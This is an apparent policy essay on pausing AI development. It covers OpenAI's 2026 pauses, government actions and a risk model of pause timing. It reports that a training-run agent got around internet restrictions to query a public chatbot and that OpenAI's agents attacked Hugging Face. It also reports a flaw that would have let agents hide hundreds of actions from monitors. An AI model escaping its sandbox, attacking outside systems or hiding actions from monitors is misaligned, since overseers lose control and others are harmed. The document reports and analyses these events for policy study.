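The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* makes a broader case against trying to stop AI. It argues that knowledge can't be uninvented once it has spread, that capital, fear and expertise in many places drive the race, and that governments should instead control the most dangerous uses. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban on ideas, but the paper's alternative helps less when the dangerous use is AI research itself. Governments would then have to monitor inference, which raises the problems of privacy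 and hidden chips.

Whether states would accept such monitoring is a political question. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both national regulation and international agreements, though less so about national regulation. It adds that political will could change dramatically once AI begins to transform the world. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. But inspectors would find ideas and model weights harder to track than missiles, since ideas can't be counted and a model's weights fit on a disk.

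### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI has already stopped tool-using inference as well as training, though only briefly and only for its most capable models. On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of its training runs got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had judged the run safe on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. It stopped the run and then, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested its defences further.

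OpenAI included inference in its pause because an agent with tools can affect outside systems whether or not its weights are changing. A rule with the same wording would slow research considerably, though that was not the aim. Without tools, a model can propose an optimiser and write the code for it, but a person has to run the test and report the results back. The rule would remove most of a research agent's speed advantage over a chatbot, but it would not affect ordinary question-answering. Less capable models could presumably have kept working during the pause.

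OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference with its frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. The company said it would not resume the run in which the incident happened. To test its repairs, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it restarted. A law against tool-using inference would probably need an exception for this kind of security work, and regulators would then have to check what else the agents did under the exception.

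An earlier pause also affected inference. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier inference in its research clusters for any job that could run code or use tools that might have internet access. It let jobs resume one by one after a security assessment. It separately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI later acknowledged that these steps did not halt all research.

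The September incident also showed that stopping a training run can be difficult in practice. The run should have shut down automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. Outside inspectors shouldn't rely on a company's logs alone, because even a company with full access to its own systems can miss problems like these.

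### A model of when a pause reduces risk

A pause that holds may still not make the world safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyses this with a mathematical model that has two sources of risk. Having an AI model of a given capability creates some risk every month (state hazard), and moving to a higher capability creates further risk (step hazard).

In the paper's main scenario, computing power keeps growing while a laboratory pauses for 12 months. A pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the laboratory's total exposure to risk during the wait, because the early model is not very dangerous. It then reduces exposure by 0.201, because the laboratory resumes with more computing power and spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. If exposure is a cumulative hazard in the usual sense, the net reduction of 0.173 raises the chance of avoiding disaster by about 19%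 in relative terms. The benefit shrinks as the pause starts later and disappears at 12.8 months, after which a pause raises total risk.

The saving assumes that step hazard rises in proportion to speed. Moving twice as fast then doubles the risk per month but halves the number of months, so the total risk of the steps stays the same. If the risk rose faster than that, rushing to catch up after a pause could cancel the benefit. The paper notes that the AI Futures Project has warned of a very fast takeoff when an agreement ends and the overhang of unused computing becomes available, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists the same overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. Methods that AI researchers discovered during the halt would make the catch-up even faster.

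The model is less favorable to a hardwired pause. With no growth in computing, the later saving disappears, and a pause in which people learn nothing adds exposure equal to the monthly hazard times its length in months. A ten-year hardwired pause would therefore have to be justified by what people learned about safety in the meantime, or by benefits outside the model, such as time for institutions to adapt. A broad ban on AI research could remove much of the reason for pausing, unless it allowed work on safety.

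The numbers come from an invented scenario, so the 12.8-month date has no direct meaning for policy. The advantage of pausing early applies more generally if the assumption about speed holds. During a pause, a model that can do research or act through tools also presents more danger each month than one that can only answer questions. MIRI reaches the same conclusion about timing for a different reason, which is that it wants governments to act before anyone builds a model that can automate AI research.

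### What governments have done

Governments have so far acted against the use of particular models rather than against training. The Australian Institute of International Affairs reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it pointed out that the weakness that prompted the order could already be reproduced in rival systems. The order shows that a government can stop a company's models from serving customers, but not that it could prevent a laboratory from using a model privately.

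Pressure for a wider ability to halt AI has come largely from inside the industry. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among those who signed the July letter asking Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems that are already running, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinated capability checkpoints and embedded evaluators in September. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal the same day.

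Neither the US nor the Chinese government had agreed to slow AI through regulation when Nautilus interviewed Fithian and Holliday that autumn. The hardwired pause assumes that both governments already want to stop, provided each can verify that the other has. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part of the plan, though he expects it could change quickly if AI-driven cyberattacks crippled critical infrastructure.
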